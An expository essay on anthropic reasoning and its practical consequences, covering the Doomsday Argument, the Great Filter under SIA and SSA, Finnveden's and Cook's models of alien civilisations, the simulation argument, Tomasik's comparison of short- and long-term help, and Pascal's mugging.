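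Mogensen suggested that those people could avoid concluding that extinction is near by supposing that they are not important after all. Perhaps the problems are so large and institutions so slow that nothing anyone does will change the risk. The present generation would then be as ordinary as later ones, and its position would no longer be evidence of early extinction. Supposing instead that the risk will never fall helps little, since at 15% per century humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting 450 years. Mogensen leaned towards denying the present generation's importance over accepting that the end is near, but he did not know whether this would make reducing extinction risk a low priority.

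One possible reply, which Mogensen did not discuss, uses the idea of decision weight. A world where nobody can change the risk has no decision weight in a choice between ways of reducing that risk, so the agent can choose as if its efforts might succeed. A UDT agent also does not shift prior weight towards worlds where it is powerless when it notices how important it appears to be.

The reply has a limit, because effort uses resources even where it is useless. Suppose a programme uses 1 unit of resources in every world and gains 20 in worlds where people can affect the risk. If those worlds have half the prior weight, the programme has an expected net value of 9. If Mogensen's argument persuades an agent who updates to put the chance of having any influence at 2%, that agent will value the programme at −0.6 and give up. The UDT agent carries on, but only because it gave substantial prior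 weight to worlds where people have influence. With a prior weight of 2%, it would give up too. Worlds where people have no influence don't affect a comparison between two ways of preventing extinction that use the same resources, but they count fully in a comparison between preventing extinction and feeding the hungry.

In a 2025 comment on *birds and mammals independently evolved intelligence*, a LessWrong user gave similar advice for a different reason. The user argued that we should behave as if there were no doomsday, even if we cannot say what is wrong with the argument for one. In the user's example, your parents give you $1,000,000 when you are born and then cease to exist. If you were rational in your first nanosecond, you would conclude from the Doomsday Argument that you were unlikely to live much longer than a nanosecond, and you would spend everything at once, which nobody would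 want their earlier self to have done.

Bostrom's doomsayer would answer that the first nanosecond is untypical and that nearly all later moments avoid the error. The user argued that this doesn't help if the untypical moment is when the money is at stake. SSA favours beliefs that are accurate for most of a life, but a policy has to be judged by what it gains and loses. The story assumes a lot, though, as an argument about humanity. A prior that gives most of its weight to a long life is plainly reasonable for babies, because they are known to usually live longer than a nanosecond, but there is no comparable record for civilisations. Another participant in the thread accepted that acting on such reasoning would be irrational, but still asked why we do not see any aliens.

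## The Great Filter and the weighting of possible worlds, 2010–2025

Another pessimistic argument about humanity's future starts from the empty sky and relies on SIA. The observable universe contains about 10²² stars, and most of them seem to have formed before the Sun, so other civilisations have had plenty of time to appear. One that could travel between galaxies might by now have changed a large region of space, but nobody has seen a sign of one. It must therefore be extremely unlikely that a lifeless planet gives rise to a civilisation that spreads through space and lasts. The economist Robin Hanson called whatever makes this so unlikely the Great Filter. It may include the origin of life, the evolution of intelligence and the dangers of advanced technology. Humanity has passed some of these steps and has others ahead of it.

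In *Beware Future Filters*, Hanson estimated that humanity would have less than a 1% chance of spreading if just a tenth of the filter, measured logarithmically, still lay ahead. If one star in 10²⁰ produces a spreading civilisation, for example, a tenth of the filter is a factor of 10², which leaves a 1% chance. Humanity could survive without spreading, but only by stopping every would-be coloniser for ever.

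### Grace's argument

Grace (2010) argued in *SIA doomsday* that most of the filter is probably still ahead, even if the steps humanity has passed look about as hard as those to come. SIA favours worlds with many observers in our position. Many more civilisations reach our stage if the hard steps come late rather than early, but nearly all of them then fail.

Suppose that out of a million planets, exactly one produces a civilisation that spreads, and that nobody knows where the difficulty lies:

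| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations that reach our stage | 10 | 100,000 |
| Civilisations that go on to spread | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of spreading, from our stage | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

With equal prior weights, humanity has about a 5% chance of spreading. SIA multiplies each possible world's weight by the number of civilisations at our stage in it, which favours the late filter by 10,000 to 1 and lowers humanity's chance to about 1 in 50,000.

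Hanson had adopted SIA partly because it blocks the Doomsday Argument, and he reported Grace's result under the title *Very Bad News*. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* explains that SIA can cancel one doomsday argument and create another because people usually know more about the present population than about the future one, but do not know how many creatures at our level live on other planets. SSA multiplies the probability of a world by the share of its people who are at our stage, and SIA multiplies it by the total number of people, so together they multiply it by the number of people at our stage. In the ordinary Doomsday Argument that number is the same whether the future is short or long, so the probabilities do not change. In the filter case it can differ enormously, as in the first row of the table.

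Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, compared three principles, at most one of which can be correct. Grace found that all three imply a greater risk of extinction than people otherwise think, although SSA gives different results under some assumptions. Rejecting SIA therefore does not reliably avoid this conclusion.

One early reader who had seen no flaw in Grace's model withdrew that judgement in *SIA won't doom you*, objecting that every argument about the filter depends on time and that we know roughly how old the galaxy and the universe are. If civilisations could begin to appear only recently, for instance, the sky would be empty even without a large filter, because none would have had time to spread. Xu and Shulman later replied, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, that the possibility of living in a simulation weakens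 the inference.

### Copies times influence

Even if Grace is right about what to believe, what anyone should do differently is a separate question. Each column of the table contains one civilisation that spreads. The late filter increases the number of civilisations at our stage but reduces what each can expect to achieve by the same factor.

Suppose, for example, that in a sparse world a single civilisation like ours can reach 1,000 galaxies, while in a crowded world 1,000 such civilisations can reach one galaxy each. The two worlds have equal prior weight, and SIA favours the crowded one by 1,000 to 1. If all these civilisations decide alike, a policy that improves each galaxy they settle by 1 unit gains 1,000 units in either world. Since the prior weights are also equal, the two worlds have the same decision weight.

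If people had to choose between a project that works only in the sparse world and an equally good one that works only in the crowded world, they should therefore go by the prior. With prior odds of 3 to 1 for the sparse world, they should choose the project that works there, even though SIA favours the crowded world by more than 300 to 1. An agent that updates by SIA and considers only its own effects reaches the same decision. It is almost sure that it lives in the crowded world, but its choice would affect 1,000 times as many galaxies if it lived in the sparse one.

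Lukas Finnveden made the general argument in 2019. He considered the possibility that no civilisation can leave its solar system. Life could then be very common without anyone noticing, and people on a vast number of planets could be facing the same decisions as us, but each group could affect only its own system. The important quantity is the fraction of the universe that civilisations like ours eventually control, and Finnveden thought this would be roughly the same whether a great many civilisations stay at home or a few spread almost everywhere. He concluded that people should mostly rely on the estimates they would have made without anthropic reasoning.

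Finnveden admitted the match is only rough. Humanity seems to have appeared fairly late, and latecomers lose more territory if civilisations can travel between galaxies, which gives some extra weight to worlds where they cannot. But if travel is impossible because technology stops advancing early, less is probably at stake in those worlds. He did not try to measure either effect.

Influence also has to shrink as the number of copies grows, and some kinds of influence don't. Suppose a different policy gives 1 unit to the people now alive and has no later effect. It gains 1 in the sparse world and 1,000 in the crowded one, an average of 500.5, while the policy that improves galaxies gains 1,000 in each. Helping the far future is then about twice as valuable as helping the present. Someone who used the same prior but ignored the other civilisations would have thought it about 500 times as valuable.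 Counting linked decisions barely affects the choice between ways of improving the far future, but it greatly reduces the advantage of helping the far future over helping the present. Finnveden recognised a related exception for someone who cares only about people and animals that already exist. He thought most of that person's expected impact comes from worlds where humanity is very unlikely to leave the solar system, though he had no idea what that would mean in practice.

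Work against extinction may count equally under both filters or far more under the late one, depending on how it changes every civilisation's chance of spreading. Multiplying that chance by 1.01 adds 0.01 spreading civilisations in each column of the first table. Adding a tenth of a percentage point to it adds 0.01 under the early filter but 100 under the late one, so the late filter would dominate the decision. However, a danger that stops 99,999 civilisations out of 100,000 has probably stopped many that foresaw it, so it is hard to believe that any ordinary precaution would add so much.

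### How crowded the universe is likely to be

Finnveden then built a model to estimate how much of the universe others will have taken. He left out worlds where spreading is almost impossible, because humanity cannot affect the far future of the universe in them. For the rest he wanted f, the probability that an Earth-like planet eventually produces a civilisation that travels between galaxies. It is the product of three fractions:

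- the fraction of such planets on which life appears;
- the fraction of those on which life develops into a civilisation;
- the fraction of civilisations that send probes to other galaxies.

For the origin of life, he adapted a 2018 estimate by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. He deliberately chose a low median, one origin of life per 10¹⁰⁰ planets, because he meant to argue that life is common. He spread the second fraction evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 in 1,000 and 1, and the third between 1 in 10,000 and 1.

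For the other inputs, Finnveden used estimates of when Earth-like planets formed, and assumed that a civilisation takes about 4.5 billion years to appear on one, as ours did, and that probes travel at 80% of the speed of light. He calculated that N, the number of planets from which an intergalactic civilisation could already have reached our galaxy, is about 1.74 × 10¹⁶.

Nobody has arrived, which has probability (1 − f)ᴺ. This observation practically rules out values of f above 10⁻¹⁵ but hardly affects values below 10⁻²⁰. Finnveden then multiplied the weight of each possibility by the expected number of copies of us, which is proportional to the first two fractions. The third fraction doesn't affect this number because it concerns what happens after our stage.

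The two adjustments pull in opposite directions and leave only a narrow range. The prior is almost flat over the orders of magnitude that matter, so the weight of each order of magnitude is roughly proportional to

f × (1 − f)ᴺ

This is greatest when f is about 1/N, or 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷, the value at which the expected number of civilisations to have reached us by now is one. The weight therefore falls on universes about as crowded as they can be without making the empty sky very surprising. Finnveden computed a median of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. When he moved the prior median for the origin of life from once per 10¹⁰⁰ planets to once per planet, the computed median rose only to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷.

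He then simulated the spread of civilisations through a region containing about 400 billion galaxies, which he represented by 100,000 points. In expectation, others have already colonised 95% of the reachable universe by the time probes from Earth arrive. Without us, others would later have reached about 70% of the remaining 5% according to his summary, or 64% according to his main calculation, and the rest would have stayed empty.

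The 95% is an average over copies of us, so it is what a randomly chosen copy should expect. At the median value of f, Earth's probes arrive first in only 0.5% of the space they can reach, and others would eventually arrive at almost all of it. Emptier universes contain fewer copies of us, but each copy gets far more space. Weighting universes by the number of copies times the influence each has lowers the share that others would have reached to 64%. This figure is better for making decisions because it includes both factors. Under other assumptions about speeds, planets and the time civilisations need, it ranged from 49% to 81%.

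Theories in which civilisations became possible only recently, for example because gamma-ray bursts had sterilised planets until then, could change the conclusions more. Finnveden guessed that anthropic reasoning might favour such a theory by a factor of ten or a hundred, but he thought it unlikely that conditions had changed so suddenly in so many galaxies.

A follower of SIA treats the 95% as a forecast. Finnveden preferred anthropic decision theory, which uses the same number only to weigh the effects of a choice. An astronomer might still want a forecast, and in *Anthropics and Fermi* Armstrong applied his method of scoring predictions to guesses about whether our galaxy contains another civilisation. As before, adding the scores leads to SIA and averaging them leads to SSA, but the method also supplies a natural reference class for the average, namely everyone whose estimates are linked.

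A reader suggested that Armstrong pick a penny, treat it as biased 99 to 1 towards heads, and offer people bets on it for a day. He would learn from his losses that what he observes does not depend only on how he makes decisions. Armstrong answered that an agent with a reasonable prior would learn from the tosses, whether it thought in terms of probabilities or decisions. This is a good reply about pennies, but it leaves open whether the astronomer should add or average, and Armstrong thought that nothing in the problem itself could settle that.

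### Survival or a better future

If others will take most of the space that humanity leaves, extinction costs the universe less than it would otherwise. Finnveden wrote the value of the far future as

s × p × (v − qa)

Here s is the volume of space that Earth's descendants would get if they survived, and p is the probability that they survive. A unit of space is worth v if they get it and a if aliens do, and q is the fraction of s that aliens would take if Earth's descendants did not survive. Improving the future raises v, and each unit increase in v gains sp whatever the aliens are like. Preventing extinction raises p, and the gain per unit increase in p is s(v − qa), which depends on the aliens.

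The value of preventing extinction can be compared with what it would be if alien civilisations had no value. With q at 0.64, it is 36% of that baseline if they are as good as ours, 68% if they are half as good, and 164% if they do as much harm as ours does good. Finnveden concluded that people who expect good things of other civilisations have some reason to work on the quality of the future instead of on extinction, and that those who expect harm have some reason to do the opposite. He made an exception for extinction caused by AI, because a hostile AI would probably colonise space itself. Preventing one would therefore improve what Earth sends out, so it counts as work on quality.

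For a person who expects the future to be bad, the value of human colonisation can change from negative to positive. If colonisation from Earth would do harm, but colonisation by aliens would do more than about one and a half times as much harm, humanity does good by colonising first.

These are moderate adjustments. Estimates of the size of the far future differ by tens of orders of magnitude, so Finnveden doubted that the presence of aliens would change anyone's mind about whether to work on the far future. He thought the result might matter a little when people divide their efforts between helping humanity survive and improving the quality of its future.

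The result also depends on particular values. Finnveden assumed total consequentialism, on which the goodness of an outcome is the sum of all the good and bad in it, and that value rises in proportion to resources. Someone who cares more about humanity having its first thousand galaxies than its next two thousand cannot use the formula. He thought an average utilitarian who accepts SSA should probably act as if life were extremely rare, because a lone civilisation has the most control over the average. He also assumed a very large but finite universe, since neither SIA nor anthropic decision theory has a settled way of counting copies in an infinite one.

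### Decision-worthiness

In 2022 Tristan Cook explicitly included influence in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. "Grabby" civilisations, an idea from Hanson and colleagues, expand at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light and visibly change the space they control. Cook calculated the "decision-worthiness" of each possible world, his term for how much you should act as though you were in it.

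For a total utilitarian it is

m × N × g × V

and for an average utilitarian it is

m × N × g × V / F

The prior weight of the world is m. N now stands for the number of civilisations, within a volume the size of the observable universe, that arose when ours did on a planet like ours and see no grabby civilisations. N is close to zero in very crowded worlds, where nearly every civilisation would see a grabby one. The fraction of civilisations that become grabby is g, so N × g is the number of civilisations containing copies of you that go on to spread. Cook left out the ones that stay at home because they control so little. That is safe only if actions today still affect a grabby civilisation long afterwards. Otherwise, the civilisations that stay at home matter just as much.

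V is the volume a grabby civilisation from Earth holds after it has run into its neighbours, and Cook assumed that influence is proportional to V. F is the fraction of the universe that all grabby civilisations fill together. An average utilitarian divides by F because Cook supposed that civilisations create people in proportion to their resources. Suppose two worlds have the same m, N, g and V, but one has no unrelated grabby civilisations, while in the other they fill nine times as much space as the descendants of your copies. A total utilitarian gives the two worlds equal weight, but an average utilitarian gives ten times as much weight to the first, where your choices affect everybody.

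The factor g cancels the pessimism of Grace's argument when choosing how to act. For a given number of grabby civilisations, a smaller g means that more civilisations reached our stage, so SIA in effect divides the prior weight of each value of g by g. Weighting by decision-worthiness then multiplies by g, which restores the prior.

Two of Cook's simulated worlds show how someone can believe one description of the world and still have good reason to plan for another. In the world with the highest likelihood under SIA, out of a million draws, 2.5% of civilisations like ours become grabby. About 7,000 grabby civilisations appear in a volume the size of the observable universe, and one from Earth would get 0.1% of the space in its future light cone, the region that anything leaving Earth could ever affect. In a world that a total utilitarian would bet on, 90% of civilisations like ours become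 grabby, about 150 appear in the same volume, and one from Earth would get 31% of the space in its future light cone.

Cook ran the model with three priors, from one on which intelligent life is fairly easy to one on which it is very hard. This table gives the weight that each approach puts on humanity being alone in the observable universe:

| Approach | Life easier | Middle | Life harder |
|---|---|---|---|
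| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Decision-worthiness, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Decision-worthiness, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |
| SSA, with civilisations at our stage as the reference class | 64% | 85% | 92% |

Total utilitarians should therefore act as though they will have neighbours, which agrees with Finnveden, while average utilitarians should mostly act as though humanity is alone. Armstrong found the same pattern in his work on the Doomsday Argument, where average utilitarians bet as though they accepted SSA.

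Cook also found conditions that reverse these results. If planets around stars that live longer than the Sun can certainly support advanced life, SSA favours a universe with other grabby civilisations. An average utilitarian who expects very profitable trade with such civilisations should act as though they exist, because trade lets her influence their resources too. A total utilitarian who is nearly certain that civilisations will fight over space should act as though there are none, since the losers' resources would be wasted. These are toy models, but they show that a world's weight depends on what people expect to be able to do there.

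The model implies a negligible chance of contact with a grabby civilisation in the next thousand years, even under SIA. Cook thought the results mattered mainly for the design of advanced AI, because an AI's values or commitments might last until contact and help determine whether conflict follows.

A reader raised a problem with multiplying by volume. If some future technology let civilisations reach an unlimited region of space, worlds with that technology could have enormous decision-worthiness even if almost no one lived in them. Cook agreed and suggested that this might be a form of Pascal's mugging.

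### Decision-relevance and the question of who counts

In 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online forum for people who try to do as much good as they can, set out to make Cook's idea more precise. It treats a world as a complete description of reality, including whatever the agent does. Choosing an action A then changes only how likely each world W is, and the gain in expected utility from A is

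Σ [P(W | A) − P(W)] × U(W)

By Bayes' rule this equals

Σ [P(A | W) / P(A) − 1] × P(W) × U(W)

Only the bracket depends on the action. The product of the other factors measures what the post calls the world's decision-relevance. Since the changes in probability add up to zero, one can subtract the average utility of all worlds from each world's utility, so a world's utility matters only relative to that average.

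The post then breaks decision-relevance into three factors:

P(W) × (value of the part we affect directly) × (1 + correlation multiplier)

The middle value is measured relative to the expected value across all worlds. The multiplier is the size of the part of the world where others' decisions are correlated with ours, divided by the size of the part we affect ourselves, times the strength of the correlation. For a causal reasoner it is zero. In the earlier example, the sparse world gives 1,000 × (1 + 0) and the crowded one gives 1 × (1 + 999), so the two are again equal. These are the factors of decision weight, arranged differently.

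The formula cannot replace examining particular actions. A world can be far better than average even if no action is evidence for or against it. Its decision-relevance is then high, but the bracket is zero for every action, so the world never affects a choice. The stake of an event avoids this problem because it compares the available responses directly.

The formalism is more useful for comparing anthropic rules. Each one becomes a way of weighting worlds, in addition to their prior probability:

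| Rule | What it multiplies the prior by |
|---|---|
| SSA, counting only observers identical to you | 1 if you exist in the world, otherwise 0 |
| SSA, counting civilisations at our stage | your exact copies' share of all agents in such civilisations |
| SIA | the number of your exact copies |
| Cook's total utilitarian | the resources your copies' descendants will control |
| Cook's average utilitarian | the share of all resources that those descendants will control |

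The comparison showed that two earlier authors, Finnveden and Cook, had used the name anthropic decision theory for different methods, which both applied to people who want the greatest total good. Finnveden weighted worlds by the number of exact copies, as SIA does, while Cook weighted them by the resources that the copies' descendants will control. The post attributes this to the theory's definition, which allows many versions. The criticism is fair for Finnveden's figure of 95%, but less so for his 64%, which accounts for the space each copy gets.

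All the methods in the table count only exact copies, a restriction Armstrong had questioned in a comment on Finnveden's work. He compared a theory on which only Earth has life, and is certain to have it, with a theory on which every planet has life with probability 1/2. SIA favours the first theory by 2 to 1, because on that theory someone is certain to be in your exact position. A total utilitarian who follows Armstrong's anthropic decision theory also counts agents elsewhere who reason in a similar way. With a million planets, and one such agent on each inhabited planet, the second theory has an expected 500,000 linked decisions, and the first has one. Finnveden had written that SIA and anthropic decision theory always agree on what a total consequentialist should do in such problems, but that assumes the only linked agents are exact copies.

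The disagreement may be small in practice, because a theory that singles out one planet is complicated and, as Armstrong said, starts with little prior weight. Finnveden's model also avoids such theories by assuming that our route to civilisation was ordinary, so copies of us become more common as life in general does.

The 2025 post nevertheless recommends counting agents who are not exact copies, at least for people who care impartially about the far future. One method counts approximate copies, who closely resemble us but whose civilisations could have arisen at another time. The other counts the people in each civilisation who most influence what it sends into space, which in our case are perhaps the ten or ten thousand most influential people in AI. According to the post, nobody had yet used either method to estimate the density of civilisations.

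The choice between counting exact and approximate copies of us matters most for very crowded universes. Exact copies must see an empty sky, so once there is more than about one spreading civilisation per reachable region, further crowding reduces the resources that their descendants can control. Approximate copies can arise earlier or later and need not see an empty sky. Their total resources rise until civilisations fill all the space, and then stay level. Someone who counts approximate copies would therefore give a packed universe as much weight, apart from its prior, as one that is only just full. In either universe, others would take most of the space if humanity died out.

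This depends on our decisions being linked to those of aliens who are merely similar to us, and the post gives no estimate of how strong that link is. Armstrong's own theory did not cover links that are only probable. If there is no link, and influence is still proportional to resources, a world where humanity is alone counts for more than an equally probable crowded one, because no one else would be there to use the space if humanity died out.

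## Simulations and very large stakes, 2013–2021

Some of the copies that share our decisions may be computer programs. A civilisation that had spread through space could run detailed simulations of its past, and the people in them might have the same experiences as the originals. Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that anyone who believes our civilisation will one day run many simulations of its ancestors should also believe that we are probably in one now.

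Bostrom's version of the argument, from 2003, leaves three possibilities. Either nearly all civilisations like ours fail to reach the stage where they could simulate people like us, or nearly all that reach it choose not to, or most people with experiences like ours are simulated. The simulated people must resemble us closely enough that we can't rule out being among them. If they all had tentacles, for example, people with arms would know they weren't simulated.

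In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson imagined a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, created so that one guest from the future could attend. The simulated partygoers would have less reason to save for a retirement they would never reach, or to help the poor in Ethiopia, which the simulation leaves out. Work to prevent human extinction would also seem pointless to people in a simulation that was going to end that night.

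### Acting as if unsimulated

A participant in *Irrationality Game III*, a LessWrong discussion where people posted unusual opinions and their confidence in them, proposed a different response. The participant argued that an updateless agent should make any decision that could affect the far future as if it were unsimulated, because such a decision has large effects outside a simulation. It should make purely short-term decisions as if it were simulated. The participant thought it meaningless to ask for the probability of being simulated, since the agent chooses for all its copies, some simulated and some not.

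Decision weights show when this rule works. Suppose a world without simulations of us has a prior weight of 0.9, and a world with a million of them has a prior weight of 0.1. Each world contains one unsimulated Earth. The agent must decide whether to take a bet and whether to help civilisation expand into space, two choices adapted from the discussion. The bet loses 1,000 units for an unsimulated copy and wins 1 unit for a simulated one. Expansion gains a billion units on an unsimulated Earth, but in a simulation it overloads the computer and ends everything early, losing 100 units.

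| Copies | Prior weight | Number | Bet, each | Bet, total | Expansion, each | Expansion, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated | 1 | 1 | −1,000 | −1,000 | +1 billion | +1 billion |
| Simulated | 0.1 | 1 million | +1 | +100,000 | −100 | −10 million |

The agent should take the bet, although there is a 90% chance that no simulations exist, and it should expand, although simulated copies, if any exist, probably outnumber unsimulated ones. Both answers agree with the rule. But if the loss in each simulation were more than 10,000 units, or if there were a trillion simulations and each lost more than 0.01, the stakes for the simulated copies would determine whether to expand, as they already do for the bet. The rule is a shortcut for such calculations, and it gives the wrong answer when the simulated copies together have more to lose than the unsimulated one has to gain.

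The stakes of the bet must also be things that the agent can only consume, such as chocolate bars. When another participant suggested betting with dollars, the rule's author pointed out that an unsimulated agent could spend its money on something with long-term effects, so the bet would no longer be a short-term decision. The author found it hard to think of any purely short-term decision in which being simulated would matter.

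The other participant objected that the rule works only for people with very impartial values. When the computer crashes, the people inside lose everything and gain nothing from a success on an unsimulated Earth, so UDT might suit saints better than ordinary people. The author replied that an agent can give more weight to people of a particular kind. It can, but doing so can reverse the result. If the agent counts only the people alive at the time, and expansion is worth 1 unit to them on an unsimulated Earth, the policy of expanding loses about 10 million units.

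Simulated people may also be able to have large effects. Dai suggested in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that many simulations of our universe may be running in universes with far more computing power, and that we might be able to leave some of them, for example by exploiting a flaw in the computer running them. Long-term decisions could then matter most if we are simulated. Nobody has much idea how likely this is.

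### Tomasik's calculation

The rule covers short-term and long-term decisions separately, but someone with a limited amount of money has to choose between them. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik 2016) compared the two. Tomasik used "far-future fanaticism" for the belief that an action's short-term effects are negligible beside its effects over billions of years. He had probably held this belief until about 2013. His example of short-term help was replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer. His long-term example was spreading the idea that it is wrong to simulate ecosystems full of suffering animals.

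The calculation uses five quantities:

- E is the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two, measured in human life-years.
- N is the amount that a civilisation on the verge of colonising space will go on to produce, on average.
- T is how much more it matters to influence a year of future experience than a year of present experience, because future minds may feel more intensely and be easier to help.
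- D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future.
- F is the share of all future experience that belongs to simulations of planets at our stage, in enough detail to include most of their inhabitants.

Tomasik first treated the agent as a single person who reasons by SSA and follows causal decision theory. For every E years of experience on an unsimulated planet at our stage, there are FN years in simulations of such planets, so the probability of being unsimulated is

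P = E / (E + FN)

This assumes that civilisations simulate each intelligent species about as often as it occurs. Long-term work succeeds only if the agent is unsimulated, which makes it worth P × N × T × D. Short-term help works in either case and is worth E. Dividing one by the other gives

long-term / short-term = TD / (E/N + F)

He then repeated the calculation for an agent who chooses for all its copies, as in Armstrong's anthropic decision theory. For each unsimulated copy there are FN/E simulated ones. If they all work on the far future, only the unsimulated copy achieves anything, and the total is NTD. If they all help in the short term, the total is E × (1 + FN/E), or E + FN. The ratio of the two totals is the same as before.

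Tomasik set D at 10⁻³. One factor of ten reflects the difficulty of knowing whether trying to shape the far future will do more good than harm. He might be 75% confident that an action will reduce insect numbers, but only about 53% confident about a typical action aimed at the far future. Another factor of a hundred accounts for the possibility that later generations or AI systems will override what people achieve now. He set T at 10⁴, since even a 0.01% share of experiences 10⁸ times as intense as ours would raise the average that much. He set F at 10⁻⁶, guessing that simulations of the past would make up 10⁻⁴ of future experience and that 1% of them would cover a period like ours.

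With these figures, and E/N too small to matter, long-term work is 10⁷ times as valuable as short-term help. Without simulations, long-term work would be 10³¹ times as valuable if E/N is 10⁻³⁰. Tomasik thought that long-term work would probably still prove more valuable after more careful analysis, but he considered all his inputs very uncertain. If T were 1, D were 10⁻⁵ and F were 10⁻⁴, short-term help would instead be ten times as valuable as long-term work.

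The ratio barely depends on the size of the future. It can never exceed TD/F, however large N is, because a larger future contains proportionally more simulations in which short-term help takes effect.

### One agent or all its copies

The two calculations give the same ratio for different reasons. For the single agent, simulations make long-term work less valuable because the agent is probably in one. For the agent who chooses for all its copies, simulations leave the value of long-term work unchanged and multiply the value of short-term help. The difference matters a great deal to anyone unsure whether the simulations will ever exist.

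Suppose there is a 1% chance that F is 10⁻⁶ and a 99% chance that nobody runs any simulations of planets like ours. With Tomasik's other figures, and E as the unit of value, the results are roughly:

| | No simulations (99%) | Simulations (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, long-term work | 10³¹ | 10⁷ | 10³¹ |
| Single agent, short-term help | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All copies, long-term work | 10³¹ | 10³¹ | 10³¹ |
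| All copies, short-term help | 1 | 10²⁴ | 10²² |

The single agent again prefers long-term work by a factor of 10³¹. The agent who counts all its copies prefers it by a factor of 10⁹, only a hundred times larger than it would be if the simulations were certain.

Tomasik had met people who reasoned like the single agent. They argued that they might be unsimulated, in which case long-term work would have astronomical value. They thought short-term help could never have that much value, so the far future must dominate. He also quoted a joke that makes the same argument: if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like Napoleon even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental hospital, because if you are right your actions matter a great deal. Tomasik answered that short-term help does have astronomical value in expectation, because the copies in all the simulations give it too, and he counted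 a good deed once for every copy that does it rather than only once, as their argument does.

An updateless agent who adds up everyone's welfare must count every copy, and so must agree with Tomasik here. So must a causal reasoner who uses SIA, which in this example favours the world with simulations by 10²⁴ to 1 before the prior is taken into account. The rule from *Irrationality Game III* is still correct about where long-term work has its effects, but it gives no reason to ignore short-term help.

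Some of Tomasik's critics doubted that a good deed is worth much more when a trillion copies do it for a trillion copies of the same insect. He found their view implausible and replied with Bostrom's argument that in an infinite universe every possible experience happens somewhere whatever we do, so if duplicate experiences added no value, no action would matter.

He was more worried that the simulators might use spare computing power to run more simulations. If 10% fewer animals meant that each simulation of Earth needed 10% less computing power, and the simulators therefore ran 10% more of them, replacing lawns with gravel would hardly reduce suffering. Multiplying the number of copies by the good each does in its own simulation would then overstate the total, because the number of copies depends on the policy.

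### Simulated observers and the late filter

Grace counted only civilisations that arise naturally. Mark Xu and Carl Shulman's 2021 paper, *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, also counts simulated ones. If the filter is late, many civilisations reach our stage, but almost nobody is left to simulate them. Xu and Shulman suppose that a civilisation that spreads between galaxies would create, per galaxy, a trillion times as many simulated observers in our situation as there are natural ones in the late-filter world. SIA then favours expansion and simulation over Grace's hypothesis by a trillion to one.

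Doubts about simulations make little difference to a follower of SIA. Even if the chance that simulated people are possible and conscious were only one in a million, the odds would still be a million to one. Xu and Shulman saw no consistent way to accept such enormous factors in Grace's argument and reject them here.

The number of simulations is greatest when civilisations colonise most of the available space. This takes only about one spreading civilisation per reachable region, because colonisation is fast compared with the time a civilisation takes to appear. Beyond that point, how often civilisations succeed makes little difference under SIA, so SIA no longer implies that unsimulated civilisations like ours usually fail.

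Xu and Shulman did not endorse SIA themselves. They preferred an approach closer to Armstrong's, which they thought better at avoiding "certain sorts of self-destructive anthropic confusions". They gave no example there, but one would be a woman who becomes a trillion to one confident that she is in a short simulation, and so stops trying to prevent extinction. Her copy on the unsimulated Earth reasons the same way and also stops, with disastrous results. In Armstrong's theory, the unsimulated copy keeps its full weight in the decision, however many simulated copies there are.

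A reader of the post thought that the argument was less reassuring than it sounded. SIA implies that we are almost certainly simulated, in which case we learn little about filters in the world outside. But if we are not simulated, the simulated copies no longer count and Grace's argument applies in full. The reader also saw the simulation hypothesis as adding a new way for humanity to fail, because if we are simulated, we will almost certainly never reach the simulated stars. Simulating an early civilisation takes far less computation than simulating one that spreads through space.

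Another reader distinguished what they believed from how they would act. They cared more about the universe as a whole than about their own future, and thought that human choices matter much more if we are not in a simulation. They therefore planned to act as if we were more likely to be unsimulated than they believed, and were mainly interested in what SIA implies in that case, which is a late filter.

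The reader was right to weight the possibilities by what people can achieve in them, but did not apply that weighting to the late filter. Finnveden argued that, in choices about the far future, it roughly cancels the advantage that SIA gives to a late filter. Someone who acts as if they are unsimulated because the stakes are greater in that case therefore has no reason to plan for a late filter.

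### Stakes without a limit

A world with a tiny prior weight can still determine an agent's choice if nothing limits what the agent could achieve there. Yudkowsky named the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $5 and threatens, if you refuse, to use powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Each added arrow means repeating the operation that has one fewer arrow. Even 3↑↑↑3, with three arrows, is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high.

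You will think the stranger is lying, but it is hard to be sure enough to dismiss his threat. A prior that favours simple worlds does not help much, because 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write. Even if his story takes a thousand extra bits to describe, which makes it about 10³⁰¹ times less probable, the expected number of deaths is still unimaginably large.

Tomasik called far-future fanaticism a mild form of Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky has complained that people apply the term to any charitable cause with high stakes, whether or not the probability of success is low. Tomasik's own discount for influencing the far future was only 10⁻³, so the complaint has some force here.

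Hanson proposed that the probability of being able to affect N people should fall in proportion to N. They cannot all have sole control over one another's fate, so almost everyone in a world with that many people must lack such power. If the probability is k/N for some constant k, the expected number of people affected is k, however large a number the stranger names. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty and objected to it with an example. Suppose a being offers to save a googolplex of lives (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) for $5 and opens a fiery portal in the sky to prove its power. You would still have to disbelieve the offer, because no evidence that a human could ever receive would overcome a penalty of one in a googolplex.

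Tomasik thought that disbelief might be correct. A universe with enough computing power to hold a googolplex of people probably also contains a comparable number of fake offers, with portals, that its inhabitants stage as jokes or tests. Nearly all your copies who see a portal would therefore be seeing a fake one.

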